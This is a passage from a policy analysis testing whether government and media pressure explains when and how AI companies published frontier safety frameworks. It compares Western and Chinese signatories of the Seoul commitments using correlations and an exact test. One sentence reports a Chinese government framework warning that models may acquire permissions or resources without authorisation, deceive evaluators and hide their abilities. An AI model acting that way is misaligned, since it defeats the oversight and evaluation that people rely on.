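That account may be true, but it changes the theory. If companies adopt in order of how far pressure outweighs what they would lose by giving in, a ranking of pressure alone would not predict the order, and nobody has measured those losses. The media ranking fits Google and Meta better, since Google received about three times as many mentions as Meta in the Brazilian sample, but it fits Anthropic badly.

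### Amazon and xAI

Amazon and xAI faced less pressure and published late, which fits the pressure explanation but also almost any other. Amazon, for example, released its first Nova models only in December 2024, two months before its framework, and an earlier framework would have had much less to cover.

The text of Amazon's framework is better evidence that outside demands mattered to the company. Amazon described the framework as "consistent with" its endorsement of the Seoul commitments, alongside a company principle that success and scale bring broad responsibility. According to AWSInsider (2024), signatories had promised "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Amazon's framework includes the promise not to deploy such a model but omits the promise not to develop one. A company doing the least that would count as keeping its word might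 leave that out, but a cautious lawyer could also have cut it from a framework the company sincerely wanted.

Amazon later used its framework. Krishna (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, reported tests under it and concluded that the model was safe to release "as per our commitments made at the 2025 Paris AI Safety Summit". The commitments were made in Seoul, and Paris was the deadline for meeting them. But the wording suggests that Amazon's own researchers saw the framework as an obligation the company had taken on at a summit.

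xAI gave no outside reason at all. The draft that xAI (2025) dated 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened, mentions neither Seoul nor any government request for a framework. It opens with the statement that the company is developing its systems "to take into account safety and security". The date and the unfinished state of the text both suggest that someone needed a document by that day. So does the delay that followed: with no summit attached to its deadline for the next version, xAI missed it by more than three months.

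Elon Musk's beliefs are the main alternative explanation for xAI's framework. He had warned about AI for years before most politicians took an interest, and he may have wanted a framework regardless of what they said. But his beliefs do not explain why xAI, then almost two years old, released an incomplete draft on the opening day of a summit in February 2025. Public opinion may also have influenced what the framework covers. In the August version, xAI called loss of control "one of the most salient risks of AI within the public consciousness", although it also described the exact scenarios as speculative.

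### How far to trust the stated reasons

Meta and Amazon cited a promise to governments, OpenAI cited one as a secondary reason, and Anthropic mentioned one only to note an overlap. Google DeepMind and xAI cited none. These statements are not enough to show which companies acted because of pressure and which acted freely.

Companies naturally credit one piece of work to every promise it satisfies, so citing a promise proves little about why they did the work. OpenAI, for example, presented its framework in December 2023 as a way of meeting its July promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it described the new commitments as in line with "steps we have already taken". In February 2025, ahead of the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) listed the same framework as progress on the commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. The Seoul commitments cannot have caused the framework, because it was five months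 older.

A company's failure to mention outside pressure also proves little about whether pressure influenced it. Google DeepMind and xAI both published their frameworks within days of a summit without mentioning it. A company may prefer to look as though it acted on its own initiative, particularly if it expects to argue later that regulation is unnecessary.

Companies also say different things to different audiences. In a document for the British government, Anthropic praised the government for advocating safety frameworks, agreed that they were important, and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt them. It then wrote, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy." Anthropic was admitting to political influence if "this" refers to the government's advocacy, but it could also refer to Anthropic's own wish for wider adoption, in which case the company was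 claiming to have acted on its own initiative. Its September announcement, written for the general public, contains no such sentence.

Meta's and Amazon's references to Seoul deserve more trust than OpenAI's because neither company had published a framework before it signed, and both published just as the promise fell due. However, they described their frameworks only as "in line with" or "consistent with" the promise, and neither wrote that it had published because of it.

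The acknowledgements are probably more reliable than the stated motives, since a company gains little by inventing an acknowledgement. Anthropic thanked METR for help, and Amazon later thanked it for feedback on its framework, so METR advised both the first company to publish and one of the last. Expert advice of this kind could spread frameworks through the industry without senators raising the subject, although companies may have been more willing to listen after senators raised it.

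### Completeness instead of date

The result barely changes if the companies are ranked by completeness instead of date of adoption. Anthropic and OpenAI tie for first (rank 1.5 each), Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon tie in the middle (4 each), and xAI is last (6). The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.81 with political attention and 0.06 with media attention. A fit with the political ranking at least this good would occur by chance in one case in thirty, the same as for the dates.

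METR's count from March 2025, soon after the late companies published, gives 0.77 and 0.28. The media figure rises because Google DeepMind, which ranks second for media attention, had all nine elements and so joins Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. All of these figures are weak evidence, since moving one company by one group can change them noticeably.

Completeness and date of adoption have a correlation of 0.85, because Anthropic and OpenAI lead on both, so completeness is not an independent test. Whatever led these two companies to adopt early could also have made their frameworks thorough.

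Individual companies do look different when judged by completeness, however. OpenAI no longer appears out of place, as it shares the top rank. Meta now fits the political ranking, because its framework is about as complete as that of Google DeepMind, with which it tied for exposure. The pressure on Meta may have affected the contents of its framework even though it did not speed up its adoption. xAI fits less well than before, because it received more political attention than Amazon, and more media attention if mentions of Musk count, but wrote a less complete framework.

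If pressure mainly produced documents that committed companies to little, exposure should predict the date of publication better than it predicts completeness. The two political correlations, 0.83 and 0.81, are too close to suggest this. But with six companies, only a very large gap would be detectable, and the completeness scores for Anthropic and OpenAI describe frameworks they had revised since 2023.

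## Three occasions when governments asked many companies for the same thing

The dates when the six companies published their frameworks are hard to interpret, partly because politicians asked the companies for different things. Two senators asked Meta when it would withhold a model from the public, while hardly anyone in government asked Amazon about dangerous models. A company that acted later than another may have resisted the same pressure for longer or faced a weaker demand.

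On three occasions between July 2023 and February 2025, governments asked many companies at once for the same thing. The wording was nearly the same for every company, so it can't explain why some did more than others. Researchers who study shareholder activism look for waves of identical proposals for the same reason.

When governments ask many companies for the same thing, the responses alone cannot show what those companies would have done without the request, because all of them received it. The same request can also require more of some companies than of others, and governments don't choose at random whom to ask. The responses can still show whether companies under more pressure from elsewhere responded more fully, and whether companies acted when the request fell due.

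### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection, a chatbot start-up) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find faults, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their models can do. They did not promise to write a safety framework, so their conduct shows how they respond to government requests in general.

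Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

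OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the gap between the two groups arose because the first group's business practices were better aligned with the commitments. That would explain the gap without greater pressure on the most prominent companies, which the White House approached first. The first group's two extra months should not have mattered much, since both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the scoring. The membership of the groups supports the hypothesis. The first consisted of companies that built large general-purpose models, while the second included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which mainly sell software. Wang and colleagues consider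 some of the commitments inappropriate for such companies, because a company that develops few models has few weights to protect.

Inflection signed in July but scored 37%, the same as Adobe. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, which probably left few people to publish anything. Without Inflection, the first group's average rises to 74%.

Comparing companies within the first group avoids much of this problem, because they all signed the same text on the same day. This group includes five of the six Western companies in the main comparison (xAI never signed). Those five companies' scores have a rank correlation of 0.92 with the political ranking and 0.36 with the media ranking. No published study has calculated these correlations. The 0.92 is the highest value the tied ranks allow and would arise by chance one time in thirty.

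The order also holds without the commitments that have little to do with severe risks. On the six indicators for attacking models to find faults and protecting model weights, OpenAI and Anthropic each met five, Google met three, and Amazon and Meta met two each (counted from the published scores).

But the scores don't show whether signing led the companies to change anything. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' behavior as of early 2023, and their automated search looked for actions since the beginning of that year, so a company could earn credit for work it had finished before July. They recommend regular progress reports partly to clarify which actions companies would not have taken anyway. The four highest scorers are also the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum. The adoption dates followed the same pattern, and the possible causes are the same.

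Political contact can also raise a score directly. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with government, because both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. A company that wants to work closely with officials tends to rank high both for exposure and for keeping its promises.

The request also differed slightly between July and September. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. A July signatory behind the frontier, such as Amazon, could have argued that none of its next models was covered. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model regardless.

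There is no sign that the White House commitments alone were enough to get companies to publish safety frameworks. According to METR's December 2025 list, eight of the sixteen signatories had published one. These were Cohere, NVIDIA and every July signatory except Inflection, and all eight had also signed the Seoul commitments. None of the six companies that signed the White House commitments but not the Seoul ones had published a framework. This is weak evidence, because few of those six build models near the frontier.

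### The British request before Bletchley

Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, made a more relevant request in September 2023, when she asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies ahead of the Bletchley summit. On 27 October Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their replies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The UK government also lists a reply from Inflection, which MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) describes as a late addition. The list does not include any Chinese company or xAI, which Musk had announced only in July.

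The UK government asked about nine areas of safety. Six largely repeated what companies had promised the White House, but one of the new ones was "responsible capability scaling". The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) uses the term for what is essentially a safety framework, with thresholds set in advance, safeguards for each and preparations to pause. It recommends thresholds concrete enough for observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has crossed one. It also recommends that companies inform the authorities when a model crosses a threshold, and again before releasing it.

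But the government did not ask companies to adopt such a framework. It called its guide a "potential menu" and said it was not mandating any combination of policies. A company could therefore comply with the request by describing whatever policies it already had and, if it had no scaling policy, saying so.

Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, scored the replies and published the results through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. They compared each reply with the 42 practices in the government's guide, and gave two points if the company met the practice, one if it might and none if it did not. The table shows the results beside what each company offered on capability scaling.

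| Company | Scaling policy in October 2023 | Score | First framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published the month before | 82% | September 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Exploring risk categories with matching safeguards | 75% | May 2024 |
| Microsoft | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy | 75% | February 2025 |
| OpenAI | In preparation, with a new team | 74% | December 2023 |
| Amazon | None published | 58% | February 2025 |
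| Meta | None published | 48% | February 2025 |

The three scores in the middle differ by about one point out of 84, so their order means nothing. The scoring was also quick, and it was hard on the companies in one respect, because the government published the 42 practices on the same day as the replies. Anthropic had already sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*. But the government had consulted companies while writing the guide, so some may have known roughly what it would contain.

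A second set of judges, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reached a similar result despite starting with very different views. MIRI wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Nate Soares, who wrote its assessment, would have given every company a failing grade, but he ranked Anthropic first, closely followed by OpenAI, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. His colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the replies more closely, considered OpenAI and Anthropic about equal but otherwise agreed with his order. All the reviewers put Amazon second to last and Meta last.

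Meta's answer does not fit the pressure explanation well. It was the weakest, even though two senators had asked Zuckerberg much the same question in a hostile letter four months earlier. Gray described the company as "fighting the brief at several points". Meta's low score partly reflects its business, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took off most points for the security of model weights and for monitoring misuse, both of which conflict with giving models away. Although the request was worded the same for every company, agreeing to it would have been harder for Meta. Amazon did not have this conflict, but it sent a short reply whose best part was about guarding its data centres. It was also the company that politicians had pressed least.

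Anthropic wrote that it had a policy on capability scaling, OpenAI that it was preparing one, and Google DeepMind that it was exploring one, while the others offered nothing of their own. The companies later published frameworks in that order. They therefore already differed before they answered the British request, and the request did not remove those differences.

Google DeepMind's reply is the most informative because the company did not publish a framework until seven months later. Google DeepMind (2023) told Donelan that several people from across the company were already working on one. The company planned to assign each model to a risk category before training, monitor its performance during training, and then apply that category's safeguards unless an expert committee agreed to relax them. This supports the view that Google DeepMind would have written a framework without the Seoul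 summit, which determined only when the company published it.

### OpenAI's October announcement

OpenAI announced its planned framework, and the Preparedness team that would write it, the day before the British government published the replies. At the time, OpenAI called the document a Risk-Informed Development Policy, but later copies of its reply use the name Preparedness Framework throughout.

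The reply was obviously shaped by the government's request, since its sections follow the government's areas closely, down to controls on training data. The timing of the team's announcement was very probably a response too. OpenAI presented its progress report as part of its contributions to the summit, and it announced the team while still recruiting for it. It also opened a contest for ideas about how people might misuse its models, partly to find candidates. A company usually has little reason to publicise a team at such an early stage in a particular week unless somebody is waiting for an answer.

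It is much less clear whether the British request led OpenAI to create the team. OpenAI already had its July promises to keep and a rival's new policy to match. It also reported in its reply that outside experts had tested GPT-4 for weapons assistance, cyberattacks and self-replication before its release in March, so the company was already familiar with most of the risks the new team would study.

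Amazon, Meta and Microsoft received the same request with the same deadline, and none of them announced a framework of its own, so the letter alone was not enough to produce one. It might have been enough for a company that was already inclined to act. An internal OpenAI plan from before September would settle the matter by showing whether the company already intended to create the team. Without such a document, the safest conclusion is that the summit made OpenAI describe its plans in October and may have sped them up.

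Anthropic had already been drafting its policy for months, so the September request cannot have started that work.

### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

In May 2024 governments explicitly asked companies for a safety framework. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. In it, each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, give examples, and describe the safeguards that would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could do so, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

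Unlike with earlier promises, anyone could check whether a company had kept this one by looking for the framework on its website on the day of the deadline. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not yet given that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Outsiders can discover such a lapse only if somebody tells them.

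Three of the sixteen companies had already published safety frameworks when they signed. Of the other thirteen, only Naver published one before the end of January 2025, and six more followed in February, the month of the Paris summit. The remaining six published nothing during the rest of the year that METR counted as a framework for severe risks.

This is the clearest sign in the record that a government request changed what companies did. Companies working to their own schedules would be unlikely to finish in the same month, after eight months in which only one of them had published. If better models were the cause, the dates should have followed each company's product releases. The bunching is weaker evidence about whether companies would have published eventually, because a deadline can bring forward work that was going to happen anyway. But almost none of the companies that missed the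 deadline published in the following months, as more might have if most had been writing frameworks for their own reasons. This suggests that the deadline affected more than timing.

The summit date mattered even to a company that had already kept its promise. Google DeepMind published an updated framework on 4 February, the week before the summit, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025).

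### The twenty signatories

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. They were NVIDIA, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025) reported that Zhipu had been the only Chinese signatory until then. The table shows which of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR.

| Signatory | Home | Signed | Framework by December 2025 |
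|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | May 2024 | Yes |
| Anthropic | United States | May 2024 | Yes, before signing |
| Google | United States | May 2024 | Yes, before signing |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | No (summary of existing practices) |
| Inflection | United States | May 2024 | No |
| Magic | United States | February 2025 | Yes, before signing |
| Meta | United States | May 2024 | Yes |
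| Microsoft | United States | May 2024 | Yes |
| NVIDIA | United States | February 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | May 2024 | Yes, before signing |
| xAI | United States | May 2024 | Yes |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | No |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | No |
| Zhipu | China | May 2024 | No |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | Yes |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | Yes |
| Mistral | France | May 2024 | No |
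| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | Yes |
| Samsung | South Korea | May 2024 | No (on-device AI only) |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | No |

Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework: nine of the eleven American companies, none of the three Chinese ones and three of the other six. IBM and Samsung each produced a document, but METR does not count either as a framework for severe risks. IBM's document summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung's covered only AI that runs on its devices.

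The count stops at December 2025 because California's law took effect in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026.

### An exact test

The contrast between nine out of eleven and none out of three looks large, but with so few companies it could be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, measures how easily. Five of the fourteen American and Chinese companies did not publish. If nationality made no difference, any three of the fourteen would be equally likely to be the Chinese ones. There are 364 ways to choose three companies from fourteen, and 10 ways to choose three from the five that did not publish. The probability that all three Chinese companies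 would be non-publishers is therefore

**10 ÷ 364 ≈ 0.03**

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published before the Seoul commitments existed, so their frameworks cannot be responses to them. Without these three, six of eight American companies published. There are then 165 ways to choose three companies from eleven, and still 10 ways to choose three non-publishers, so the probability doubles to

**10 ÷ 165 ≈ 0.06**

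Other reasonable choices move the figure further. The table gives the same calculation for several of them; no published study has made it.

| Comparison | Published | Chinese published | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American signatories | 9 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0.03 |
| Americans without a framework before Seoul | 6 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 0.06 |
| The same, also without Magic | 5 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 0.08 |
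| Every signatory outside China | 12 of 17 | 0 of 3 | 0.05 |
| Signatories outside both China and the United States | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0.24 |
| Americans and Chinese who signed in May 2024 | 7 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 0.30 |

The third row leaves out Magic because it had published in mid-2024, long before it signed. The last row shows how much the result depends on MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed three days before the deadline. Without them, the Chinese group has only one company, Zhipu, which is too few for any test to show much.

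Signing late doesn't fully excuse MiniMax and 01.AI for not publishing frameworks. NVIDIA joined on the same day and had a framework on METR's list by March, and the two companies had until December to do the same. But they may have signed for reasons that had little to do with frameworks, such as appearing beside Google and OpenAI in the week of an international summit. The result is also fragile, because if one of the three Chinese companies had published a framework, the probability of seeing so few Chinese frameworks by chance would be 0.18 instead of 0.03.

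Even a low probability would show only that Chinese and American signatories behaved differently. They differ in many ways besides their exposure to Western public pressure. The commitments created one of these differences, because signatories agreed to set their thresholds with input from their "home governments", which for Zhipu meant the Chinese government rather than the British or South Korean one.

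### Mistral and the other Western exceptions

Mistral, the leading French developer, is a counterexample to any simple explanation based on public pressure. It is a Western company that signed in May 2024, and France hosted the summit that served as the deadline, but Mistral had still published no framework by December 2025.

Neither the capability of its models nor its size convincingly excuses Mistral for not publishing the framework it had promised. The Seoul commitments apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Mistral could argue that it had none. But Cohere and Naver, which were no closer to the frontier, both published frameworks, and so did Magic, a small start-up.

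A better answer is that Mistral, though Western, was not very exposed to political pressure. French politicians mostly treated it as a national champion to protect. In November 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the European Union should leave models like Mistral's to codes of conduct rather than binding rules. No parliamentary committee sent the company anything like the senators' letter to Zuckerberg. On this view, Meta and Mistral are a useful comparison. Both released the weights of important models, so they had similar reasons to dislike a framework, and both signed on the same day, but only Meta, which was under heavy political scrutiny, published one. However, Meta also had far more lawyers and policy staff, and a single pair of companies is not enough to separate the effect of scrutiny from that of staffing.

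If Mistral counts as unexposed because its own government was friendly, then location in the West is a poor measure of exposure, which weakens the comparison between American and Chinese signatories because it depends on that measure. Including Mistral makes little difference to the numbers, however. With Mistral and Cohere added to the American companies, ten of thirteen Western signatories published, and the probability of finding no Chinese publisher by chance is 0.04.

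IBM is a second exception and has attracted less notice. It is American, sells to the same cautious businesses as Anthropic and Cohere, and had made both the White House and Seoul promises, but it responded by describing what it was already doing. Two other countries each had one signatory that published a framework and one that did not. In South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, Naver wrote a framework for severe risks, while Samsung wrote about its devices. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 published a framework and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory, did not. Companies with the same home government, promise and deadline still responded differently.

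## What Chinese developers promised and published

The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and 01.AI, have not published the safety frameworks they promised. Fourteen other Chinese companies signed only a domestic pledge with different terms. These developers are the closest available comparison group with little exposure to Western pressure, but their own government also made demands of them.

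### The Chinese pledge and the Seoul text

In December 2024 seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek, ByteDance's cloud business, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, did not sign. A government ministry guides the alliance, so the pledge had implicit state backing, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025).

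Some of the Chinese pledge's wording is identical to that of the Seoul commitments, which Singer thinks directly inspired it. But the two texts differ most on the points that define a safety framework.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit | Disclose "safety and security governance measures"; no specific document or deadline |
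| Thresholds | Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Response | Follow explicit processes if a model reaches a threshold | Outline processes for identifying and reducing risks |
| Halting | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | No such clause |
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Have experts attack models before each release or update |
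| Open-source models | No separate clause | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | Encrypt data, restrict access, detect poisoned training data, test systems for weaknesses |

A company could keep the Chinese promise on transparency without writing a framework, because the pledge allows it to warn the public of risks in a service agreement. The clause on baselines comes closest to a capability threshold, but it doesn't specify which risks need a baseline or what a company must do when a model crosses one. The testing clause prioritizes general abilities such as reasoning, and uses in education, health care, finance and law, while weapons do not appear anywhere in the pledge.

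The fourteen companies that signed only the domestic pledge therefore broke no promise by not publishing a framework. At least some of them had a chance to promise more, since Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. He suggests that the domestic pledge lacks red lines because the government wanted to look welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. If so, pressure from Beijing may have helped keep a halting clause out.

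The pledge changed slightly in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that the new version referred to the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios" and had five new signatories. Elmgren, Singer and Guest point out in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. An anonymous reader of that article objected that the second round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that month how they were implementing the first pledge. Such disclosures would be evidence of some compliance, but a report on current practice is not a policy on what a company will do if a future model is dangerous.

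### What the companies published afterwards

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot do not appear to have published a safety framework since. The evidence is firmer for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which the Future of Life Institute checked in June 2026, than for Moonshot. In December 2025, Z.ai indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

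*The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) notes that Z.ai's investor prospectus highlighted that it was the only Chinese signatory at the Seoul summit. But an independent tracker had found no evidence by the February 2025 deadline that Z.ai had implemented the commitments in any of their five main areas.

Z.ai's conduct changed in August 2026, when it released GLM-5.3, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. It first offered the model through its own services, where it could filter requests and monitor use. It planned to give access next to selected security teams, then to other developers, and to release the weights only after further safety tests. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights (ChinaTechNews'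 *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

This resembles acting on an if-then commitment, except that Z.ai had not published the rule beforehand. The company also indicated that the weights would follow in two weeks, so the tests had little chance of changing the plan.

Western companies seem to have influenced Z.ai more directly than Western politicians did. In an internal letter that July, co-founder Tang Jie promised about 10 billion yuan for research into the inner workings of AI models. He referred to foreign developers that had delayed releases because of risk, and borrowed research terms that Anthropic and OpenAI had made popular. *Inferential Gap* also attributes the promise to Z.ai's more capable models, worries about its legal and reputational risk, and the money it had raised since listing its shares in January. Western pressure could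 still have reached Z.ai indirectly, if it was one reason American companies had been cautious.

Other Chinese companies have taken precautions without publishing a framework. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but did not disclose the results. In October 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for cyberattacks.

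### A framework from a state-backed laboratory

The clearest Chinese counterpart to a Western safety framework came from a non-profit. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has state backing, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and the two organizations intended it as a model for other developers.

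Zhang and colleagues explain that the framework has two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protections and oversight before going further. A "red line" marks unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework specifies which tests developers should use to check for this. Developers should also predict a model's abilities before training, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. On paper, the framework goes further than Amazon's and xAI's, neither of which has conditions for halting development.

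The laboratory also used the framework in an assessment of Chinese and foreign models, which it published at the same time. The assessment used testing software from the British government's AI Safety Institute and reached version 1.5 in February 2026 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*).

No Senate committee had power over this laboratory, so an AI developer can write such a framework without direct Western pressure. That weakens the claim that the Western companies wrote theirs only because of pressure. It doesn't show that those companies would have published without pressure, because a non-profit has less to lose than a company by promising to hold back a model. The laboratory also has state support, so its framework may have been a response to pressure from Beijing.

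The Shanghai framework also built on Western work, so if pressure produced the first Western frameworks, it may have contributed indirectly to this one. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes Chinese safety papers as close counterparts of Western ones, and cites a Concordia AI database in which the number of Chinese papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50–60 by mid-2026. Chinese researchers were clearly encountering ideas about severe risks without any hearings or campaigns aimed at them.

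A foreign audience may also have influenced the laboratory. It belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network whose main function is to represent China in international discussions of AI, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Wanting international standing is a weaker pressure than a legislator's threat, but it is still outside influence.

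### Safety results for 857 models

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, published a much broader count of what Chinese developers disclose. It covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express, 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, which leaves 13 in neither group.

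A result counted as a disclosure only if it was specific and concerned a named model. It could be about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or how well the model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. A general statement that the company had tested a model or trained it to be safe did not count.

SemiAnalysis also didn't extend a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). A company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would therefore score 10%. Counting companies instead of models gives a less extreme picture. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which three of thirteen Chinese developers (23%) had published results of risk evaluations. SemiAnalysis warned against using its percentages to rank companies by safety,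 because companies name and divide their models differently.

The count doesn't show that the companies ran no tests, because they could have kept the results private. It also doesn't show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major models, but a count of every small model Google has released since 2021 might also give a low percentage.

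SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous abilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Most Western frameworks depend on these tests.

### Pressure from Beijing

Chinese developers faced a lot of pressure at home, mostly about other risks. Under registration rules from 2023, China's algorithm registry lists 3,739 generative AI tools, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. To pass the required security assessment, developers have to train their models to conform to "core socialist values", and they probably also filter keywords (ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*). A recommended national standard from April 2025 sets numerical thresholds for these assessments across 31 categories of risk, including discrimination and unreliable service. Chinese companies were therefore used to testing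 models against thresholds before release, but for different harms.

The authorities also began to pay attention to severe risks. In February 2025, a national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

The national AI Safety Governance Framework, which is government guidance and not a company's safety framework, shows the same shift. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from September 2024, as a "toolbox" and not a law. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the second version, a year later, reflected growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The third version, published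 on 14 September 2026, warns that models may obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. According to SemiAnalysis, it still creates no mandatory duties linked to what a model can do.

These demands gave companies a reason to satisfy officials but much less reason to publish anything. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. A state-backed institute also tests Chinese models, on topics including an "appeal for power". Yet one of its 2025 updates reported only how often the models invented facts (ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*).

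Much of this is law rather than public pressure as defined here, but the guidance and the domestic pledge are closer to pressure. Singer notes that earlier pledges from the same industry alliance laid the groundwork for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company could therefore reasonably treat the 2024 pledge as a warning of future regulation.

A comparison with China therefore measures the difference between two kinds of pressure:

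**gap in adoption = effect of Western pressure − effect of Chinese pressure + effect of other differences**

Suppose Western pressure raises the share of companies with a framework by 50 percentage points, and Western and Chinese companies differ only in the pressure they face. If Chinese pressure lowers the share by 10 points, because companies put their effort into content rules, the gap between the two groups is 60 points and overstates the effect of Western pressure. If Chinese pressure raises the share by 20 points, the gap is 30 points and understates the effect. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

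### From fewer frameworks to a cause

The argument from China has three premises: Chinese developers faced less Western pressure than other developers, they published fewer safety frameworks, and no other difference between the two groups explains the gap.

The first premise is sound for 2023 and 2024 but less so afterwards. DeepSeek became world-famous in January 2025, and the US government put Z.ai on a trade blacklist the same year. Neither company responded by publishing a framework. But this attention was probably mostly about competition and national security, which a framework would not have addressed, so DeepSeek's fame is not a clean test of how companies respond to rising pressure.

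The second premise is true of companies. Luck could explain the gap among the Seoul signatories, but it probably doesn't. The Shanghai framework is an exception only if a non-profit's template counts as adoption.

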